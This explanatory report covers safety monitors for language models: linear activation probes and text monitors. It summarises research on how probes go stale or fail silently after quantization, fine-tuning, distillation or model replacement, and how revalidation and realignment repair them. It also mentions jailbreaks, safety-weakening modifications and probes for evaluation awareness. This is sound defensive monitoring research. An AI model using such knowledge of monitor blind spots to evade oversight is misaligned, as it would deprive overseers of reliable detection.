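# Retraining safety monitors for each AI model or building monitors that work across models

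## What is a safety monitor, and what ties it to one model?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed language model and flags requests or answers that the developer wants to block or review, such as those that involve help with a cyberattack. Developers also train their models to refuse such requests, but determined users still get around that training, so a monitor adds a further defence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model.

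Developers may compress a monitored model to make it cheaper to run, train it further for a new purpose, or replace it altogether, and each time they have to decide what to do about the monitor. That decision depends largely on what the monitor takes as input. Some monitors read only text, while others read numbers that the model computes internally, which mean something different in each model.

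### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Most probes read the residual stream, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes as the running sum of all previous layers' outputs. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. The models Tsatsos tested range in width from 3,584 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) to 5,120 (Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B).

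A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and predicts a property of the text, for instance that a request is harmful. To build one, a developer runs prompts with known labels through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. If the score is above a threshold, it flags the text. With logistic regression, the usual way of fitting w and b, a score of zero corresponds to an estimated 50% chance of harm, so zero is the default threshold, though a developer can choose another.

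A probe gives one score for a prompt of many tokens, so its designer has to choose which tokens' activations to use. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses the activations at the prompt's last token. Tsatsos averages them over the last eight tokens, and the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues consider averages them over the whole prompt. All of these probes take very little extra compute to run, because the model already computes the activations when it answers. Training can also require little data, as Tsatsos used 450 prompts.

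### Text monitors

A text monitor reads only the model's inputs, outputs or written reasoning. Text monitors range from very simple classifiers to a second language model instructed to look for harm, with models trained specifically as guards, such as Llama Guard, in between. Tsatsos built a simple one as a baseline for his probes, using logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a prompt. Kramár and colleagues use a language model instead. They append the user's request to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini 2.5 model, and extract a verdict from the reply.

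Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. According to Duan, text monitors are easier to reuse across models but have no access to the model's internal state before it produces an answer.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and five harmless prompts the scores 1.0, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 and −3.0. With a threshold of zero, it flags three of the four harmful prompts (a recall of 75%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%).

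A service with millions of ordinary users cannot interrupt a fifth of them, so developers often fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate. If this developer tolerates no false alarms, it must raise the threshold to 1.0, which lowers recall to 50%. Real evaluations allow some false positives; Duan reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

AUROC, also written AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The nine prompts make 20 harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. A perfect monitor reaches 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score harmless examples above harmful ones.

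AUROC can stay the same, however, even when recall falls. If an update lowered all nine scores by 2, every pair would keep its order and the AUROC would stay at 0.90, but recall at the old threshold would fall from 75% to 25%. Tsatsos found a similar drop in recall when he changed the test data instead of the model. On four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, he set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores.

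### Why a probe's weights fit only one model

Each weight in w belongs to one coordinate of one layer of one model. Models often differ in the number of activations per layer, and a probe with 3,584 weights cannot score a vector of 4,096 activations. They can also differ in depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-3-12B has 48, so a probe that reads layer 40 of Gemma has no layer 40 to read in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), who worked with these two models and Qwen3.5-9B, state the general rule in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction found in one model cannot be used directly in another, because the two spaces differ in dimensions and basis.

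The least obvious of these obstacles is the basis, the choice of axes used to represent a model's activations. A model can work equally well with many different choices. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra. The activations are a row of numbers h, which the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. If a matrix Q rotates the activations, h becomes hQ, and changing the next layer's weights from W to QᵀW reverses the rotation. The product is still (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, so the model's output stays the same, although normalization steps between layers complicate the substitution. A probe fitted to h has not been adjusted for the rotation, so on hQ it multiplies its weights by the wrong numbers.

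Little in training therefore pushes two models toward the same axes. Some coordinates do become special in practice, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), following earlier work, attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. But this would help a probe only if the same coordinates became special in the same way in both models, which training does not ensure.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared the axes of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters. The copies differed in their random starting points. For each pair, he fitted the rotation that best matched one copy's activations to the other's. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99 on a standard measure of distance from no rotation, and a random rotation would score 32.00. Tools built on one copy failed on the others. At the deeper layers, a feature dictionary fitted to one copy reconstructed another's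 activations less accurately than a constant average would have. Undoing the rotation restored most of the accuracy, but individual features still matched only partly, so rotation is not the whole difference. Pythia-70m is about a hundredth of the size of the models in most of the monitoring studies, and McCann leaves tests on models above 10 billion parameters to future work.

Larger models show the same pattern with a concept closer to what a monitor might look for. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.00 for empathy probes used within Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Dolphin. All three models encoded the information, but in different directions, and the probes barely correlated between models (−0.06 to 0.18).

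*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports the most direct test. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so an ordinary probe trained on one runs on the other without adjustment. On trivia questions, where the probes had to predict either the model's answer or the correct one, probes moved between the two models averaged an AUROC of 0.48, which is about the same as guessing. Standard probes used on the model they were trained on averaged 0.966. On safety data labeled by Llama Guard, the moved probes averaged 0.497, again about the same as guessing.

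The individual trivia results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, and several had large error margins. This spread is roughly what one would expect if the direction had no systematic relation to the new model's axes, because such a direction can line up with or against the right answer by accident. The test used only one pair of models and one layer, but it rules out the idea that matching dimensions are enough.

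### A rotation in two dimensions

As a simple example, suppose a model has only two activations, with means of (2, 0) for harmful prompts and (−2, 0) for harmless ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 uses only the first coordinate, so the means score 2 and −2, a gap of 4.

If the activations are now rotated by 30° and the probe is left unchanged, the harmful mean moves to about (1.73, 1) and the harmless mean to (−1.73, −1). The gap in scores shrinks to 3.46, or 87% of its original size. In general, the fraction of the gap that remains equals the cosine of the angle. At 90° the means lie at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the probe gives both a score of zero. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a probe refitted to read the second coordinate would separate them perfectly if the prompts cluster tightly around their means.

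Real prompts form scattered clouds of points. For two round clouds with equal spread, Tsatsos gives the formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the mean scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results below are for the unchanged probe in the example, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Rotation | Gap between mean scores | Share of gap kept | AUROC of the unchanged probe |
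|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 30° | 3.46 | 87% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 50% | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 180° | −4.00 | −100% | 0.08 |

A refitted probe would score 0.92 in every row. The score of a probe moved without refitting falls slowly at first, but beyond 90° the probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones, so it can do worse than guessing.

The angle is a less reliable guide when there are thousands of coordinates instead of two. A probe's score changes only when activations move along w. If an update moved both means five units up the second axis, every score would stay the same. Two models' activations can therefore differ a good deal without the probe losing accuracy.

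### Four ways a model can change

Quantization changes a model least. The developer stores the model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The developer does not repeat the training, the layers and axes stay the same, and the activations shift only by rounding errors.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. LoRA, a common and efficient method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model. The model's width and depth stay the same, so the old probe still runs, but its inputs may have changed. Duan took frozen probes, which are applied unchanged to a model other than the one they were trained on, and tested them on quantized and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning often made the probes much worse, while quantization rarely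 did.

A successor is a model trained further from the same base, usually on a much larger scale, and released under its own name. Chat models are successors, and so are distilled models, which developers make by training the base on text written by a stronger model. DeepSeek used 800,000 such samples for its R1 distillations. Tsatsos compared four base models with their chat and distilled successors and found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, well short of the 90° at which the probe in the example fails.

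However, a common origin does not guarantee small rotations. McCann compared two checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-70m, at 3,000 and 143,000 steps. The rotation between them was about half as large as between separately trained copies, and the early checkpoint's feature dictionary failed on the late one. Most of the training run took place between these checkpoints, so more training separates them than separates a finished base model from its chat version.

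A separately trained model starts from new random weights and may have a different tokenizer, width and depth. Even when two models have the same width and depth, as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do, the axes of their activation spaces do not correspond.

### The options after a change

A developer can refit the probe for each model by running labelled prompts through the new model, saving the activations, choosing a layer, fitting new weights and setting a new threshold. To avoid unnecessary refitting, the developer can first revalidate the old probe by checking its accuracy on labelled examples from the changed model, and refit only if the probe has become stale, meaning less accurate because the model changed.

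A developer can also reuse the old probe. The simplest way is to keep it frozen and rely on the axes having stayed close. If they have moved, the developer can use realignment, which runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. If x_old ≈ M·x_new + c, the old probe's score becomes w·(M·x_new + c) + b, which is still a linear probe, with weights Mᵀw. In the two-dimensional example, M would turn the activations back by 90°. Sadeghi and Becker fit maps of this kind between models from different families. Bakker and Louizos train the probe without a fitted map, using each text's angular distances to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, which every model processes.

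Finally, a developer can rely on a text monitor. This is the simplest kind of model-independent monitor, meaning one whose decision rule stays the same when the monitored model changes. It works with models of any width, depth or basis because every language model takes in and produces text. But a new model may write differently from the old one, which can change the monitor's accuracy.

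## What happens to a probe left unchanged when its model is updated?

The effect on an unchanged probe depends on the type of update, and published tests disagree about fine-tuning. Quantization rarely harms the probe. When a developer turns a base model into a chat or distilled model, the old probe usually ranks harmful and harmless prompts about as well as before. Small fine-tuning runs on finished chat models did the most damage in one large test, but similar runs on another model did little damage. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

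### Quantization, LoRA and QLoRA

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA trains two small matrices, A and B, which add a second term, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might shrink the input to 16 numbers and B expand them to 4,096 again. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million. The extra term still changes the layer's output for every token, and later layers build on that output, so a probe on a later layer receives different activations.

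After training, the developer can keep A and B separate or merge them into the model by replacing W with W + BA. Both versions compute the same thing, apart from rounding. For QLoRA, the developer stores W in a 4-bit format called NF4 before training.

Duan tested these updates on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with probes for four properties. The harmfulness probe used prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The refusal-compliance probe had to separate the harmless and harmful prompts of XSTest, which share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). The third probe was meant to detect personal data, and the fourth to detect high-stakes situations in texts built from templates. Duan treats the fourth probe's results as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of performance in the field.

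Duan tested up to twelve separate updates to each model: five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (trained pairs of the matrices A and B), the merged versions of those adapters, and one QLoRA adapter. One LoRA adapter taught general instruction following, one taught refusals and safe behaviour, and one taught the model to rewrite text without personal data. Duan read six layers per model and fitted five probes per layer, each on a different part of the training data. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases.

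Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model. Duan called a fall of 0.05 or more a big drop and separately counted probes that ended below 0.70 as no longer usable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
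| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 quantization cases (1.9%) had a big drop. With any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, the share of cases with a big drop stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. QLoRA did worst even though NF4 alone did little harm, which suggests that the damage comes from training on the quantized model rather than from the compression. However, the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of adapter, so they are not strictly comparable.

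The percentages are less precise than they look because the 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from just eight adapters, four per model, which Duan measured with many probes. Probes failed in almost exactly the same cases on merged and unmerged adapters, as expected, since the two versions compute the same thing. As a check, Duan trained three separate safety adapters, and their median changes differed by at most 0.024. The 43% therefore describes these two models and these adapters reliably, but it is a weak estimate of how often fine-tuning breaks probes in general.

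### Which probes suffered most

The four probes differed by a factor of seven. The last column of the next table gives the share of the distance d between harmful and harmless scores that a probe must lose before its AUROC falls by 0.05. These shares are calculated from Duan's median scores, using the formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2) from the previous section.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Big drop | Ended below 0.70 | Loss of separation needed for a big drop |
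|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 19% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 22% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 29% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | 35% |

These shares include the quantized models, which make up a third of the cases and on which probe performance barely changed. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-data probe had a big drop in more than 80% of cases, the harmfulness probe in at least half, and the refusal-compliance probe in at most 12%.

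The AUROC scale explains part of the ranking. Probes that started with a higher AUROC had to lose more separation before the drop counted as big, and the order of the two columns matches exactly. But the probes also lost different shares of their separation. By the same rough conversion, the median change reduced separation by about 31% for the personal-data probe, about 12% each for the harmfulness and high-stakes probes, and 8% for the refusal-compliance probe.

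Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow property that depends on details, such as a particular value in an otherwise identical text, and that fine-tuning displaces such details more easily than a broad concept like harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also retrained how the model handles personal data. That retraining cannot be the whole reason, because the safety adapters retrained refusals, yet the refusal-compliance probe stayed fairly stable.

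### Whether the signal moves or disappears

A probe may get worse after fine-tuning because the model no longer represents the property, or because it represents it along different axes. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a retrained one would typically have reached about 0.948. Realignment also restored the old probes, which it could not have done if the models had lost the information.

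Training can destroy the signal that a probe detects. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training method that rewarded a model when its activations matched a reconstruction of them. This removed variation that the reconstruction did not capture, and freshly trained probes failed along with the old ones. The paper also reports the more common failure, in which the information remains but the old probe can no longer read it. Probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and realigning them restored their access to the information.

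*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions that other people had modified to weaken the safety training. Some modifications collapsed or rotated the separation between harmful and benign content, while others left it intact. Retraining a probe would not help where the separation has collapsed.

### Chat and distilled successors

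Tsatsos tested much larger updates and found almost no loss. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. To make the test harder, Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of prompts that shared alarming words, then tested on each group after training on the other seven. Tsatsos also used the training groups to choose which layer the probe read.

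| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled | AUROC on chat | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The changes on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench prompts, which they had not been trained on. Of these, 1,319 sound harmful but are benign, and 655 are toxic. The changes on OR-Bench ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. On the base models, the probes were much weaker on OR-Bench than on XSTest, scoring 0.669 to 0.840, so the accuracy that carried over to the successors was modest.

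The results do not rule out a loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest extends down to −0.045, close to Duan's cut-off for a big drop. Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the eight rounds share most of their training data. The consistency across four model families is stronger evidence than any single figure.

### Why rotation need not cost accuracy

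The angles in the table describe the safety direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, the whole cloud of prompts turned, and the frozen probe lost part of the gap between the two groups. But the safety direction can also turn because the update adds a new difference between the groups and leaves the old one in place.

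Suppose an update moves the mean activation for harmful examples from (2, 0) to (2, 1.4) and the mean for harmless examples from (−2, 0) to (−2, −1.4). The direction between the means turns by 35°. A frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate still scores the means at 2 and −2, so its accuracy does not change as long as the spread along that coordinate stays the same. A retrained probe could do better, because the means are now 4.9 apart instead of 4.

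The measurements fit this account fairly well. In all eight comparisons, the probes Tsatsos trained on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base probes had scored on the base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also found lower error after post-training (the stages that turn a base model into a chat or reasoning model), using a probe for true and false statements on OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A frozen probe can therefore miss some of the usable signal in a successor and still do as well as it did on the base model.

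Even a pure rotation of this size would lower the old probe's score only slightly. On the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.930. If the old probe had lost separation only because of the 35.1° rotation, it would have kept 82% of the new probe's separation, giving an AUROC of about 0.886. That is 0.022 below the old probe's score on the base model. Its measured score on the distilled model was 0.897.

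Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. One likely reason is that a probe responds only to changes along its own weights, and part of the rotation was in other directions. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it is based on four values and the chat models show no consistent pattern.

Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned most of them about as much as it turned the safety direction. The angle shows that the model changed, but it is a poor test of whether the probe still works.

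Simulated changes can be just as misleading. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) perturbed the text representations that a safety classifier reads. A shift they equate to about 1° cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, distillation rotated the activations of individual prompts by an average of 16° to 38°, depending on the model, but the probes in the main test still worked. Real training evidently changes activations in a more orderly way than this kind of perturbation does.

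### Other tests on models from one base

The broadest later test agrees with Tsatsos's results. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The updates included changes from base to chat model, new versions such as Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, and single stages of post-training. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

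The probes' thresholds were much less stable. When Mistral-7B became a chat model, the share of harmless prompts that the frozen probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Tsatsos found a similar rise with probes at their default threshold, which flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

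Most of the internal change seems to happen during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, when the base model learns from example answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, at each training stage of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The probe directions for the supervised, preference-tuned and final reasoning versions were within 4° of one another, but the base model's direction differed from theirs by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one.

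*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same timing on OLMo-2-7B for a different property, information the model must track within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off. Two anonymous 2026 submissions summarised by Shire and Kim are consistent with this timing. *Fighting the Drift* tested frozen probes during the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and most of the gap between these and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage. *The Base Case* found, on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, that updates to an already post-trained model moved a probe's threshold less than updates to the base model did.

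Reinforcement learning may change a model even less. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as those bases, and probe AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

An earlier study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), had more mixed results. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B for figures that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country. They trained probes to predict the answers from the activations for a neutral sentence about the country. They then applied these probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers obtained through jailbreaks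 (prompts designed to get round refusals).

On many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. It did much worse on others, especially those about political figures and invented names, though the chat model's own probe often did poorly on those too. This test is stricter than Tsatsos's because the probe can fail just because the chat model answers differently from the base model.

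*NeuroFilter* (2026), by Das and Fioretto, recommends retraining probes after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim report that probes moved from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version lost accuracy at most layers. On the same pair of models, with a different dataset, they measured a slight rise in AUROC, from 0.909 to 0.913. A shifted threshold could explain both results, but neither study tested this.

Two studies of other properties compare checkpoints from a single training run. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe for errors in a model's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) scored 0.986 on the checkpoint it was trained on and 0.982 on the next one. Testing the probe on a new dataset lowered its score far more, with an AUROC of 0.770 on Qwen3-8B.

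*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes over a longer stretch of training. The probes predict whether OLMo-3 will answer a question correctly. Between an early pre-training checkpoint and the final one, the score of a probe trained on the early checkpoint rose from 0.661 to 0.698 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and fell from 0.808 to 0.744 on the maths test GSM8K. These probes were weak to begin with, but they did not collapse as McCann's feature dictionaries did between checkpoints of the much smaller Pythia-70m.

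### Why Duan found more damage

Distillation on 800,000 examples hardly affected Tsatsos's probes, but small adapters often reduced the performance of Duan's probes by 0.05 or more. No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation for the different outcomes is an inference from comparing results.

The choice of prompts probably accounts for part of the gap. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and its score started so close to 1.0 that even a sizeable loss of separation would barely change it. But probes can still get worse on XSTest. Shire and Kim cite Bakker and Louizos, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and found that standard probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points on XSTest. WildGuardMix, which supplied the prompts for Duan's harmfulness probe, does not make probes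 unusually fragile either, since Shire and Kim used it in 11 of their 18 tests without a big drop.

The choice of layers explains little of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers, including early ones that a developer might never use, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer. But a simpler probe that Tsatsos tried at every layer of every model lost at most 0.030. Shire and Kim checked 156 combinations of update and layer and found a big drop or an AUROC below 0.70 in only two.

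The choice of tokens is a more plausible explanation. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, which is usually a formatting token just before the model's reply. Training that changes how a model replies may well affect that position most. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt.

When Shire and Kim read the last token instead, the update from base OLMo-2-7B to its supervised version produced a loss of 0.048 rather than a gain of 0.003. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it is a single case. The layer and the probe's settings also changed, and the update itself switched the input from plain text to chat format.

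The fine-tuning data and the length of training may matter too. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, using one general dataset and two about safety. Their adapters had the same rank as Duan's (the narrow matrices were 16 wide), but the median loss was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, so LoRA alone does not make a probe stale.

The worst loss, 0.047, came after only 25 training steps on one of the safety datasets. In all three datasets, the average activations of harmless prompts moved further after 25 steps than after 400. A short run on a few hundred examples may therefore disturb a probe more than a long run does, which would fit the losses that Bakker and Louizos reported. But the evidence is weak, because each adapter came from a single training run and the safety dataset with the worst loss overlapped with the test prompts.

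Duan also fitted each probe to fewer than 600 prompts, while Shire and Kim used 3,200. A probe with thousands of weights trained on few examples can rely on accidental patterns that an update then disturbs. When Shire and Kim let their probes fit the training data more closely, the largest drop at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos used 450 prompts, with settings that allowed a similarly close fit, and saw no comparable loss.

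Shire and Kim call the difference between their LoRA results and Duan's unexplained. Retesting Duan's fine-tuned models with probes that average over all tokens could help narrow down the cause. Until someone runs that test, a developer cannot judge the risk from the size of the update. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization.

### Large deployed models

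None of these studies tested a frozen probe on a large commercial model before and after an update, although Google already runs probes on Gemini. The largest models with direct results have 32 billion parameters, and Tsatsos ran them in 4-bit form.

The nearest evidence from a frontier developer is indirect. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's finding, from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos, that post-training often altered how individual features influence the model's behaviour. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, and researchers measure its influence by strengthening or suppressing it. A probe can still detect a concept after that influence has changed, so the finding does not show that probes fail on such a model. But a developer who uses the same direction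 both to detect a behaviour and to suppress it has to recheck each use separately.

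## How can a silent failure be caught and repaired?

An update can break a frozen probe without any warning, so the developer has to test the probe. About 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones are enough to detect a large change in how often it flags each kind. If the probe still reliably ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, a new threshold brings false alarms back to the intended rate. If the ranking has become worse, realignment may restore it, as it did in Duan's tests on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

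### Why a stale probe raises no alarm

If a model update shifts the activations, a frozen probe still returns a normal-looking score without causing a software error. A logistic regression probe can also give a wrong classification with high confidence, because its confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated changes by adding noise to representations from Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the level of guessing, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 0.8, because the noise pushed many scores far onto the wrong side of zero. These percentages come from artificial noise, so they don't show how often deployed probes fail.

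Harmful requests are also rare, which makes missed ones harder to notice. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags about 10,000 harmless requests a day (1%) and 75 harmful ones (75%).

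If an update lowers the harmful scores by 1 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged, the probe catches only 37 harmful requests a day. The total number of flags falls from about 10,075 to 10,037, well within the daily variation expected by chance. Reviewers who check the flagged requests can count false alarms, but they never see the 63 harmful requests that the probe missed. They would have to label about 16,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests to find one miss.

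*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* says that few production teams label fresh test data each time they update a model, though it cites no survey. Text monitors can also fail silently.

### Why AUROC can miss the failure

A developer who keeps labelled prompts may still miss the problem by checking only AUROC, which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. The next table uses the same example, but now the update causes this kind of shift, and the threshold stays at 2.33.

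| Change in every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0.983 | 0.24% | 57% |
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| −2 | 0.983 | 0.001% | 9% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |

Shire and Kim measured a real update that closely resembles the third row. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the frozen probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level. Its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

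A drop of this kind can look like an improvement. In the example, lowering every score by 1 cuts daily flags from about 10,075 to fewer than 500, and the share of flagged traffic that is actually harmful rises from one in 134 to one in 13. The sudden fall in flags is a useful clue, but the developer will notice it only by tracking the flag rate, and a change in traffic could have the same effect.

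Upward shifts in scores were more common. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests that Shire and Kim ran on models with up to 9 billion parameters, and it fell by half or more only in the Mistral case. Nine of the ten updates started from a base model, but most of those tests also fed both models raw text instead of chat format, so the type of update may not be the cause. Recall rose in all ten because higher scores also push more harmful prompts over the threshold. Users are likely to complain when a service starts blocking ordinary requests, so these failures are easier to notice than a loss of recall.

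### Duan's results at low false-positive rates

Duan reports recall at low false-positive rates alongside AUROC. The table gives median changes over all updates, including the quantized models that hardly affected the probes.

| Probe | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 |
| High-stakes | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 |
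| Personal data | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 |

The harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, from 0.946 to 0.922, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. Normally distributed scores would give a similar loss, with recall falling from roughly 48% to 37%. The personal-data probe lost less recall at a 1% false-positive rate than at 5%, probably because it caught few cases at the stricter setting to begin with. If its scores were also normally distributed, its recall at 1% started at only about 19%.

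These figures probably understate the failure in deployment. To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate, an evaluator normally picks the threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts on the model being tested. Duan doesn't say that the old thresholds were kept, and Shire and Kim point out that the paper gives no false-positive rate for a frozen threshold. The table therefore most likely shows recall after the threshold was reset for each updated model.

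A deployed monitor keeps its old threshold until someone changes it, so any overall shift in scores adds to the loss. If the harmfulness scores had also fallen by half a standard deviation, recall would have dropped to about 21% instead of 37%. If they had risen by the same amount, recall would have been about 57%, but the monitor would have flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts instead of 1%.

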